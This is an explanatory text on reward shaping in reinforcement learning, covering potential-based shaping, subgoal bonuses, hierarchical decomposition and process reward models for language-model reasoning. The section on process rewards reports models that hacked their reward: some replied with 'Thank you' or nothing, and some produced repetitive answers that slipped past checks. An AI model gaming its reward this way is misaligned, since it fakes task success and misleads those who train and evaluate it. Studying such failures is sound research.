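An agent can collect reward by going in circles if the designer rewards progress towards the goal without penalizing movement away from it. Suppose an agent riding a bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal and earns a point for each metre it gets closer. If it rides in a circle 40 metres wide, it gets about 40 metres closer on one half of the circle and loses the same distance on the other half. It earns about 40 points per lap, so after 25 laps it has about as many points as it would have earned by riding to the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more. If the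 designer also subtracts a point for each metre lost, the agent gains no points from a full lap.

Researchers tell a similar story about a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that are not differences between scores assigned to states.

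### A bonus the agent can collect once

The designer can prevent loops by giving each bonus only once. The state then has to record whether the agent has already received it, or the reward will no longer be Markov. In the original *Door Key*, the agent can't drop the key, so whether it is holding the key shows whether it has received the bonus for picking it up.

A one-time bonus can still distort the route. Imagine a map on which the agent can reach the exit on its eleventh action without opening any door. A longer route passes the key on the sixth action and reaches the exit on the twenty-first. With a one-time bonus of 0.2, the two routes are worth

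$$\gamma^{10} \approx 0.904 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\,\gamma^{5} + \gamma^{20} \approx 1.008$$

The agent therefore fetches a key it doesn't need and takes almost twice as long to leave. It would make the same choice for any bonus above about 0.09. With a bonus of 0.2, it would accept a route of up to 34 actions if it got the key on the sixth action.

On this map, the agent still escapes, because once it has the key, the only reward left is for reaching the exit. But suppose the key is in a room with no other way out, and the door locks behind the agent. The agent then has to choose between the bonus and the exit reward. With a bonus of 0.2, the best policy is still to go to the exit. With any bonus above about 0.95, the best policy is to take the key and stay trapped.

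Several small bonuses can have the same effect as one large bonus. If the map contains ten keys worth 0.2 each, and the agent has time to collect them all or reach the exit but not both, collecting the keys can yield more reward. A designer who adds bonuses one at a time and compares each one separately with the exit reward may overlook this.

On the usual map, where every escape requires the key, a one-time bonus does much less harm. The agent has to pick up the key anyway, so the bonus can't draw it to a place it doesn't need to visit. It can only make the agent put slightly too much weight on getting the key early. The bonus is also most useful when the subgoal is required, as with the reward for getting past the lasers in the cooperative game.

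### Solving each part and missing the whole

A designer can also give each subgoal its own policy, trained separately. One policy might learn to leave a room and another to find the goal in the next room. Each policy can then be the best possible for its own part while the combination is poor, even if no bonus is large enough to compete with the goal.

Thomas Dietterich analysed this problem in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. His method, MAXQ, lets a programmer divide a task into a hierarchy of subtasks, each of which ends in certain states. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy. A policy is *recursively optimal* if its policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. The best policy for a subtask is the one that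 maximises the original reward plus a pseudo-reward, which the programmer assigns to the states where the subtask can end.

His example has two rooms joined by an upper and a lower door. A robot starts in the left room, has to reach a goal in the right room, and loses 1 for each move. The best value it can still achieve is −2 from the upper door and −6 from the lower door. The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the left room and another for reaching the goal, and gives both doors a pseudo-reward of 0.

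Suppose the robot is four moves from the upper door and two from the lower one.

| Door | Reward for leaving the room | Value from the door onwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Lower | −2 | −6 | −8 |

The policy for leaving the room uses the lower door, because its subtask counts only the first column of numbers. The second policy then takes the best route from a bad starting point. Both policies are the best possible for their subtasks, so the combination is recursively optimal, but it takes two more moves than the route through the upper door.

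If the programmer sets the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6, the agent compares −6 with −8 in the first subtask and chooses the right door. The correct reward for reaching a subgoal is therefore the value of being there, which the programmer usually doesn't know before solving the task. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses at these values and corrects them, but it has to solve the whole hierarchy repeatedly and isn't always faster than solving the task without the hierarchy. In practice, he used a simpler rule, giving a pseudo-reward of 0 for the endings he wanted and a large penalty, such as −100, for the others.

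A mistake in defining a subtask can prevent the robot from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the robot can also move back to the left, and the programmer decides that the subtask for the right room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. This mirrors the definition for the left room and looks natural. But from most places in the right room a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through the door. The subtask for the left room then returns it to the right room, and it goes back and forth forever. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make in his own experiments. Counting only the goal as success in the right room fixes this one, but he notes that similar errors can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

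Programmers accept recursive optimality because it makes subtasks reusable. A policy that leaves the room by the nearest door works whatever the robot has to do next, so the robot only has to learn it once. It would have more to learn if the choice of door depended on the destination. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that MAXQ lets the designer decide, for each subtask, whether the policy takes into account what comes next. If the subtask for leaving a room receives the destination as an input, it can choose the exit that makes the whole journey shortest.

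Sutton and Barto describe the same trade-off for options, which are ready-made courses of action that an agent can choose as if they were single actions. An agent that plans with only a few options has fewer choices to consider and can skip many steps at a time, so it may find a policy much faster. However, it finds only the best policy that those options allow. Adding all the single actions as choices makes the best overall policy available again, but Dietterich cites work in which the options may then slow learning down.

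### When rewards for subgoals do help

Zhai and colleagues worked out how much computation subgoal rewards can save. Their theory covers tasks in which each action's outcome is certain, each subgoal earns the same positive reward, and the agent can reach each subgoal at most once per attempt. The last assumption rules out bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly. It holds for picking up a key that the agent can't drop, or for opening a door that stays open.

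They measured computation by the number of sweeps of value iteration, which starts with a value of 0 for every state. In each sweep, it recalculates the value of every state from the rewards and the current values of the neighbouring states. Information about a reward therefore travels one step per sweep. If only the exit earns a reward and the agent starts 20 actions away, it takes 20 sweeps before the values can guide the agent from its starting state towards the exit.

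Now suppose every route to the goal passes through the same subgoals in the same order. Zhai and colleagues prove that the number of sweeps then only has to equal the longest gap between consecutive rewards. If we treat the key and the door in *Door Key* as fixed checkpoints, the gaps on the quickest route are 6, 6 and 8 actions, so 8 sweeps are enough instead of 20. The agent still takes the shortest route, because every route passes through the checkpoints.

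When different routes have different subgoals, the result is weaker. Let $B$ be the reward for the goal, $B_I$ the reward for each subgoal, and $h$ the smallest number of steps from one subgoal to another or to the goal. An agent that can't reach the goal without passing another subgoal will head for the nearest one if

$$\gamma + \gamma^h \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{B}{B_I} < \frac{1}{1-\gamma^h}$$

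The agent needs only as many sweeps as there are steps to that subgoal. Because it can't return to a subgoal, it eventually runs out of them and ends up near the goal. Another theorem gives conditions under which it then goes straight to the goal.

The first inequality is meant to prevent distraction. Suppose an agent can reach one subgoal on its next action, or another that is a step further away but begins an endless series of subgoals spaced $h$ steps apart. The near subgoal is worth at least $B_I$, and the series is worth $\gamma B_I/(1-\gamma^h)$. The near subgoal is sure to be worth more only if $\gamma + \gamma^h$ is less than 1.

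Few practical tasks meet this condition. The subgoals would have to be at least 459 steps apart with $\gamma = 0.99$, and at least 22 steps apart with $\gamma = 0.9$. Zhai and colleagues also give a range of reward ratios for the case where $\gamma + \gamma^h$ is greater than 1, but its lower end is always above its upper end, so no rewards satisfy it. They describe their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and their experiments succeeded well outside them. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem about tasks with several routes.

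In one experiment, an agent had to leave a nine-by-nine grid by one of three routes, each blocked by locked doors with matching keys. The reward for exiting was 10, and one version of the task added a reward of 2 for each key collected and each door opened. After 40 training attempts, 90 of 100 agents with these bonuses could escape, compared with 3 of 100 without them. After 160 attempts, all 100 agents with bonuses could escape, compared with 74 without them. Three algorithms that use neural networks also learned faster with the bonuses. These results matter because the agents had to explore to find the keys, whereas value iteration visits every state in each sweep.

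The researchers used another map to test whether the agents found the shortest route, which took 12 steps and offered the fewest bonuses. Longer routes had more doors to open. They kept the bonuses at 2 and compared an exit reward of 10 with one of 1,000, using a discount factor of 0.9.

| Training attempts | Exit worth 10: escapes | Average steps | Exit worth 1,000: escapes | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
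| 150 | 99% | 24.7 | 100% | 22.5 |
| 750 | 100% | 22.9 | 100% | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 100% | 23.4 | 100% | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 100% | 24.0 | 100% | 12.2 |

With the smaller exit reward, the agents settled on a 24-step route that earned 12 points in bonuses. After discounting, an exit reward of 10 is worth 3.1 on the twelfth action and 0.9 on the twenty-fourth, so the short route gains only about 2.3 by exiting sooner, and the additional keys and doors more than made up for that. When the exit is worth 1,000, the short route gains about 225, which is more than the keys on this map could make up for.

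Zhai and colleagues present this as a trade-off between quick learning and short routes, but their table suggests that a large exit reward can produce both, at least on this map. With the exit worth 1,000, the agents learned to escape just as quickly and then kept improving until nearly all of them took the shortest route. The bonuses led to the first successes, and the large exit reward determined which route the agents eventually learned. Finding the shortest route still took about ten times as many attempts as finding any route.

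The rewards for an agent that learned the team game Dota 2 follow a similar pattern. According to Zhai and colleagues, winning earned the agent a reward of 5, while destroying an enemy tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5. Each tower falls only once, and a team must destroy several before it can attack the enemy's base. Gold, which players collect throughout the game, earned only 0.006 per unit. Keeping repeatable rewards small reduces the agent's incentive to collect them forever, but how small they must be depends on how often it can collect them.

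### Scoring each step of a language model's reasoning

A written solution to a maths problem also has intermediate steps, and a process reward model scores each one. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 in which these models improved reasoning, especially in mathematics, more than models that score only the final result.

Many of the early gains from process reward models came from choosing among finished answers, not from training. In an example from *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the language model Deepseek-7B wrote 1,024 answers to each problem in a standard set called MATH. A single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the answer that the paper's own process reward model scored highest 62.6%. When the scores are used only to choose an answer, the model that writes the answers never learns what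 earns a high score.

Training on the scores proved harder. Cheng and colleagues note that Guo and colleagues, who developed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Citing the same work, they add that rewards from a neural network may lead to reward hacking. Labeling is another obstacle, because every step needs its own label, while a verifiable reward needs only the correct final answer.

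The main fault that Cheng and colleagues identify, adding up the scores, is easy to see in one of their training examples. The model first wrote three steps about how to approach the problem and then six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. The process reward model gave the steps these scores:

$$\underbrace{0.97 + 0.75 + 0.99}_{\text{planning: } 2.71} \;+\; \underbrace{0.90 - 0.53 + 0.70 - 0.70 - 0.22 - 0.32}_{\text{calculation: } -0.17} \;=\; 2.54$$

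The scores for the individual steps are sensible, since wrong steps get negative scores. But the model would have earned more by stopping after the planning (2.71) than it did by attempting the solution. Training on the sum of the scores made the planning steps more likely and the faulty calculations less likely. Like the agent that keeps picking up the key, the model learned to collect the reward for a useful preliminary step, in this case planning, without finishing the task.

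Cheng and colleagues' alternative, PURE, gives an answer the score of its worst step. In the same example, it made every step less likely, and reduced the first mistake's likelihood the most. They compared the two methods by training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the model's average on five tests fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by step 80. With PURE, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best version of the model reached 49.3%. Verifiable rewards alone produced 48.3%, but needed about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

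Scoring an answer by its worst step delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Around training step 270, the scores from the process reward model kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model being trained had begun to reply with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, so it can't penalise an answer for stopping too soon. Using the minimum score may also encourage short answers, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

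The best results came from combining the two kinds of reward. Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for a tenth of the problems, and the model earned an additional verifiable reward on those. Its average score rose to 53.3%, and training was about as stable as with verifiable rewards alone. Most of the improvement over verifiable rewards, 4.5 of the 5 percentage points, came from a single test, AMC23. The gain in stability is more important here. Checking a few final answers tied the rewards for steps back to the goal, much as Newell's condition did for subgoals.

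Even this combination failed when the researchers trained another model and doubled the weight of the process rewards. After about 360 steps, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the automatic check accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving such answers a reward of 0, but the model began repeating itself in ways that their test for repetition didn't detect.

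The scale of the scores also affects whether the model is encouraged to add steps or leave them out. If the reward is the sum of each step's estimated probability of being correct, the model can raise its total by adding steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of that probability. This is never positive, so the model has an incentive to leave steps out. For example, if every step is 90% likely to be correct, summing the probabilities gives 2.7 for a three-step solution and 9 for a ten-step one, while summing their logarithms gives −0.32 and −1.05.

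Opinions about step-level rewards still differ in 2026. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model may learn to write steps that sound correct while becoming less reliable, and Yang and colleagues observe that each additional reward gives the model something new to exploit. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates process reward models as harder to hack than models that score only the final answer. It relies on the guarantee for potential-based shaping, which doesn't apply when a developer just adds up the step scores. Cheng and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence than a general rating. Hacking appeared every time they trained on process rewards alone, though they used only one process reward model.

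*ConsensusBench* (2026) proposes rewarding intermediate results instead of the quality of the reasoning. It objects that process reward models reward text for resembling an annotated solution, whether or not the text contributes to the final answer. It therefore splits the outcome into smaller outcomes that a program can verify, such as a quantity that the solution has to establish on the way. A model can't earn these rewards just by sounding rigorous. But they are still one-time bonuses, and they can favour one route over another. If three intermediate results and the final answer each earned 1 point, a solution with all three results right but the wrong answer would earn 3 points, while a correct solution by a shorter method that needed none of them would earn 1.

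## When can extra reward be added without changing the best behaviour?

A fixed bonus for picking up the key causes trouble because the agent keeps the bonus whatever it does next. Ng and colleagues found a form of extra reward that the agent has to pay back. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$:

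$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor the agent already uses. They proved that a policy is optimal with this addition if and only if it is optimal without it. The designer can choose almost any potential, as long as it is 0 wherever the task ends. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had proved a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

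Take the version of *Door Key* in which the agent can drop the key. Let the potential be 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, and also 0 on the exit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the additions are:

| Action | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198 |
| Moving or turning with the key | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.002 |
| Dropping the key | 0.99 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Reaching the exit with the key | 0.99 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |

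If the agent picks up the key and drops it one step later, the loss of 0.2 is discounted once to 0.198, which exactly cancels the reward for picking it up. Repeating the loop therefore adds nothing to the agent's total discounted reward, whereas it added about 10 with a fixed bonus of 0.2.

### Why the additions cancel

To prove the theorem, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory of $T$ steps:

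$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure, so it cancels. The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is zero if the final state has a potential of 0. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to nothing as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials have an upper and a lower limit. That leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. For every policy $\pi$,

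$$v'_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$$

where $v'_\pi$ is the value with the added reward. All policies lose the same amount from a given state, so their order stays the same, and a policy that is nearly optimal in one version of the task is equally close to optimal in the other. On the quickest route through *Door Key*, the agent gains 0.198 on the sixth action, loses 0.002 on each of the next thirteen and loses 0.2 on the twentieth. After discounting, these add up to 0, and the return is still 0.83.

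If there is no discounting, Ng and colleagues also require that the agent reaches a final state with probability 1 under every policy.

The theorem also explains why adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step is harmless in a task that never ends but can change the best behaviour in one that ends. If the potential is $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, the formula for $F$ gives exactly $c$. In a task that ends, the potential has to rise to 0 at the last step, so that step must add $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 when $c = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. A designer who adds 0.02 per step but omits the final reward of 2 gives the agent a reason to prolong the task.

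### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved that if $F$ is not potential-based, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with $F$ is optimal without it, as stated in *Inverse RL*, a set of study notes.

A bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless in some tasks. The one-time bonus of 0.2 for the key is not potential-based, because it is never subtracted later, and it does no harm on the usual map. On the map with an open route to the exit, however, it made the agent take a 21-action detour for the key. With the potential instead of the bonus, the direct route is worth 0.904 and the detour 0.818, so the agent goes straight to the exit. The potential is safe on both maps, so a designer can use it without knowing which one the agent will face.

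Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a designer who knows the transition probabilities can construct other safe additions. In a task without an end, for example, the designer can make the average added reward equal for all actions in all states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The original converse relied on a strong assumption about which transitions are possible, and Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved a version under a weaker assumption. Additions that depend on knowing the transition probabilities are of limited use in practice, because a designer who knows them all could often calculate a good policy directly.

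### The potential where an attempt ends

Designers often calculate a potential from a formula that gives a nonzero number in every state, including the final ones. Grześ shows how this breaks the guarantee. Suppose an agent can end the task in one of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the ending with a reward of 0 whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

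The same mistake is easy to make in *Door Key*, because the agent still has the key at the exit. If the designer leaves the potential there at 0.2, the 21-action route on the map with the open exit is worth $0.818 + 0.2\,\gamma^{21}$, or 0.98. That is more than 0.904, so the agent again fetches a key it doesn't need. To prevent this, the designer has to set the potential itself to 0 at the end. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but he found that this doesn't work. In this example, nothing would cancel the 0.2, and the detour would still be worth 0.98.

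Time limits are less clear-cut. Grześ wants the potential to be 0 in the state where an attempt stops, even if the agent could have carried on from there. The agent then loses 0.2 if time runs out while it holds the key, and it can predict this loss only if the state includes the time remaining. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) instead keeps the usual potential when time runs out and accepts a small error. In its tasks, which have a 324-step limit and $\gamma = 0.99$, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With the 200-step limit in *Door Key* it is 13%, so holding the key when time runs out would be worth 0.027. The approximation is safe here because even the latest possible escape is worth more, at 0.135.

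### The same effect from different starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a designer can get the same result without touching the reward. His proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate by a fraction of the error

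$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Compare two learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts with every estimate at 0. The other receives only the original reward and starts with every estimate in state $s$ at $\Phi(s)$. If the first learner's estimates are $Q$ and the second's are $Q + \Phi$, the second learner's error is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = r + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

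This is the first learner's error, so the same experience changes both tables by the same amount and they remain exactly $\Phi$ apart. For example, when the agent in *Door Key* first picks up the key, the shaped learner has an error of 0.198 because it receives a reward of 0.198. The other learner has the same error because it already estimates that holding the key is worth 0.2.

$\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. The two learners have the same probability of choosing each action if their selection rule depends only on differences between estimates, as nearly all common rules do.

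Sutton and Barto give similar advice in their textbook. They recommend that a designer with a sparse reward leave it alone and supply an initial guess $v_0$ of the value function. If the learner estimates values as a weighted sum of features $x(s)$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat v(s,w) = w^\top x(s) + v_0(s)$$

The weights $w$ start at zero, so the learner begins with the guess and corrects it as it learns. When $v_0 = \Phi$, its errors are the same as those of a learner with the shaping reward. In practice, using an initial guess prevents the mistake that Grześ describes, because learning algorithms already treat the value of a final state as 0.

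*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the equivalence holds only under unrealistically strict conditions, because the proof gives both learners the same experience. The objection seems too strong for a table of estimates, because the two learners choose actions with the same probabilities at every step, so any particular experience is equally likely for both. The equivalence is weaker for neural networks, where an update to one state changes the estimates for others. It still holds if the designer adds $\Phi$ to the network's output as a separate term, as in Sutton and Barto's formula. But a network trained on shaped rewards has to learn $v - \Phi$, which may be easier or harder to represent than $v$.

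Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still help an agent that sees only part of its state. For example, the code that computes the potential can use the whole map, even if the agent sees only the cells in front of it.

### Optimistic and pessimistic guesses

The equivalence means that a potential can affect learning even when it contains no information about where to go. If every estimate in *Door Key* starts at 0, an action that achieves nothing keeps that estimate, so the agent can't distinguish it from an action it hasn't tried. If every estimate starts at 1, which is too high, the estimate for each fruitless action falls slightly and the agent switches to an untried one. Wiewiora cites results that, in environments without chance events, a learner whose estimates start too low may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the task to find the goal, while one whose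 estimates start high enough avoids this.

The corresponding potential is 1 everywhere except at the exit. The resulting shaping reward subtracts 0.01 at every ordinary step and cancels the reward of 1 at the exit, so the agent loses 0.01 per step until it escapes.

Lower starting values sometimes work better than higher ones. Ng and colleagues observed that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, because every optimal action then has a shaped value of 0 and every other action has a negative one. An agent could in principle recognise the right action from a single step. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a 25-by-25 grid and found that the benefit still depends on the starting estimates. If they are 0, an optimal action the agent has tried looks no better than an untried one, but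 if they are slightly below 0, the first optimal action it tries immediately looks better than the rest. This works only if the potential is accurate, and a designer who has an accurate potential has nearly solved the task already.

### How much faster can learning be?

Ng and colleagues tested potentials based on rough estimates of the time remaining. In one task, an agent crossed a grid where each move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential assumed that these five stages took equally long, so it treated an agent with two flags as having about half the time left. Ng and colleagues report that these potentials substantially reduced learning time.

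Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, looked for a limit on such gains. They count the cost of a step as the highest possible reward minus the reward received. For each pair of states, they take the policy that gets from one to the other at the lowest expected total cost, and the maximum expected hitting cost is the largest of these totals:

$$\kappa = \max_{s,s'} \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} (r_{\max} - r_t)\right]$$

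where $h$ is the number of steps until the agent reaches $s'$. They prove that $\kappa$ limits how much reward an algorithm called UCRL2 loses while it learns, compared with the best policy. UCRL2 explores systematically by assuming the best about anything it hasn't tried often enough. A lower $\kappa$ gives a better guarantee, and in this sense one reward can be more informative than another that favours the same policies.

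In one example, an agent can try to move between two states, and each try succeeds 5% of the time, so a move takes 20 steps on average. Each step carries a penalty of 0.11 in the worse state and 0.1 in the better one, so the average total penalty is 2.2 for moving to the better state and 2.0 for moving back. Giving the better state a potential of 0.1 reduces the first total by 0.1 and increases the second by 0.1, so both become 2.1.

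No potential can do better, because a potential can't change the cost of the round trip. If the journeys cost 2.2 and 0.2 instead, the best a potential could do is make each one cost 1.2. Dai and Walter prove that shaping can at most halve or double $\kappa$, as long as $\kappa$ is finite and the best average reward is below the maximum.

That result applies to learners that already explore well, and less systematic learners can gain far more. Suppose the code that computes the reward for the lock with 20 two-way choices can read the agent's position. Without discounting, let the potential be 0 at the first position and rise by 0.05 with each correct choice, up to 0.95 at the last position. A correct choice now earns 0.05 immediately, and a mistake anywhere after the first position earns an immediate negative reward. A Q-learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate, and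 chooses at random between equals, opens the lock after about a dozen attempts on average. Without the potential, the same learner needs about a million. The potential adds little for a learner that already keeps track of where the lock resets.

Dai and Walter recommend that designers first write a reward that accurately expresses the task, then put any further knowledge into a potential. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) also has an expert adapt the rewards to the learner's current policy, since a signal that helps early in training may be of no use later.

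### What a limited learner finds

The theorem compares policies by their full returns and does not cover how long an algorithm takes to find the best one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow.

For example, suppose the potential in *Door Key* is 0.5 in one corner of the first room and 0 elsewhere. This is equivalent to starting the agent with a false estimate that the corner is worth 0.5. With a typical learning rate of 0.1, each action that keeps the agent in the corner lowers this estimate by only 0.1%, so after 1,000 such actions it is still at least 0.18. Until the agent finds the exit, nowhere else looks better to it. The quickest escape is still the optimal policy, but an agent with a limited number of training steps may never learn it.

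Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such effects in 160 training runs, 10 for each condition. They used PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps, and chose their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. The agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the only gap in a wall or a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the attempt with no reward. The agent saw only nearby cells. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path, each divided by its value at the start.

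In the lava task, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than those with the straight-line potential or with no shaping, though one of these two comparisons barely reached statistical significance. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit. In another 20 runs, the agent earned a bonus for getting closer but lost nothing for moving away, and it never learned the task.

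The straight-line potential also led to more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training. The rule that the final potential must be 0 helps to explain this. Halfway to the goal the potential is −0.5, so stepping into the lava raises it to 0 and gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Avoiding the lava is still optimal, because an agent that reaches the goal gets the same total shaping reward plus the reward for the task. But early in training, an agent that rarely reaches the goal learns mostly from the immediate reward.

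A negative potential also rewards the agent for standing still, because doing so earns $(\gamma - 1)\Phi(s)$, which is positive when $\Phi(s)$ is negative. At the starting distance this is 0.01 per step, or about 3.2 over 324 steps without discounting. The agent can't gain from this in discounted terms, but PPO estimates progress over short stretches and rescales the rewards, so the theorem doesn't cover everything that affects the agent's learning. In the task with a wall, some agents with the smaller of two fields of view and the shortest-path potential went round in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential of every nonfinal state by 1, which turns the reward for standing still into a small penalty, but the loops remained, and their cause is still unknown.

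### Potentials that change during training

A designer may not know a good potential at the start and may want to improve it during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 proof by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. *Length Value Model* (2026) cautions that the guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes together with the policy.

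Whether the terms cancel depends on which value of the potential the designer subtracts. Suppose the potential for holding the key falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while the agent has it. If the designer subtracts the new value when the agent drops the key, the agent gains 0.198 for picking it up and loses only 0.099 for dropping it, so it earns 0.099 from the loop. If the designer subtracts the value from when the agent picked up the key, the agent earns nothing from the loop. Devlin and Kudenko's proof requires the second rule.

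Even then, when the potential changes, so do the values the agent is trying to learn. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite work by Adamczyk and colleagues, who used the agent's value estimates as the potential and found that this helped in some environments and hurt in others. Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of adaptive methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and considers it an open question how fast the added reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

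### Potentials for language models

Potentials could also stop a model from collecting rewards for planning without solving the problem, as happened when Cheng and colleagues added up the scores of reasoning steps. If a developer instead treats the three planning scores of 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99 as potentials, with no discounting, the steps earn 0.97, −0.22 and 0.24, and stopping subtracts 0.99. The total is 0, so the model gains nothing by stopping there. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that act over several turns, and lets the potential depend on the whole history. It also requires the discount factors to match and the final potential to be 0.

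However, the cancellation that makes shaping safe can also stop it from helping. Shaping changes the total reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, so the group-based method, which compares those totals, gives the same result as before. *PGPO* (2026) therefore estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state, and uses the change in potential at each step to assign credit to that step. This gives the model feedback on individual steps, but the theorem is about total reward over a trajectory, so it doesn't automatically extend to a rule for assigning credit.

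The guarantee also doesn't cover rewards that only resemble potential-based shaping. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), language models write reward functions with extra terms such as penalties for standing still. According to the paper, these rewards don't have the potential-based form and so carry no guarantee.

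## How do designers arrive at a reward, and how reliable is the search?

Potential-based shaping shows a designer what is safe to add to a reward, but the designer still has to choose the reward itself and the size of each term. Knox describes the usual method as a loop in which the designer writes a reward, picks a learning algorithm, trains an agent and watches what it does. If the behaviour looks wrong, the designer changes the reward and trains again.

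Nearly all designers seem to arrive at a reward by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward. Knox and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published papers on driving. Eight explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms of a sum until the agent drove acceptably.

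Rewards designed in this loop tend to include hints about how to do the task, which is known as shaping. Knox and colleagues closely studied eight of the 13 driving papers that rewarded good habits. None of the eight separated the hints from the reward for the task itself, or used a form of shaping known to be safe. Only two acknowledged the shaping, and only one discussed its drawbacks. That paper reported that its cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

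Trial and error catches obvious faults. Knox and colleagues saw no driving agent that went round in circles to collect reward, perhaps because any designer who saw this would have changed the reward. Trial and error is worse at catching faults that appear only with longer training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers compare rewards on short training runs and then train the final agent for longer. In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, longer training turned good behaviour bad.

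The loop also makes algorithms harder to compare, because the finished reward suits whichever algorithm the designer used. If a researcher removes one component of that algorithm and performance falls, the component may be useful in general, or the designer may just have adjusted the reward to work with it.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. Designers can freely adjust hints that are separate from the task's reward, and they can change the task's reward itself if watching the agent reveals an outcome that should have counted. In *Door Key*, seeing the agent leave the door open might remind the designer that it ought to be shut. Raising the reward for the key because the agent learns too slowly fits neither situation, since it changes the task to suit the learner.

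### The hungry-thirsty task

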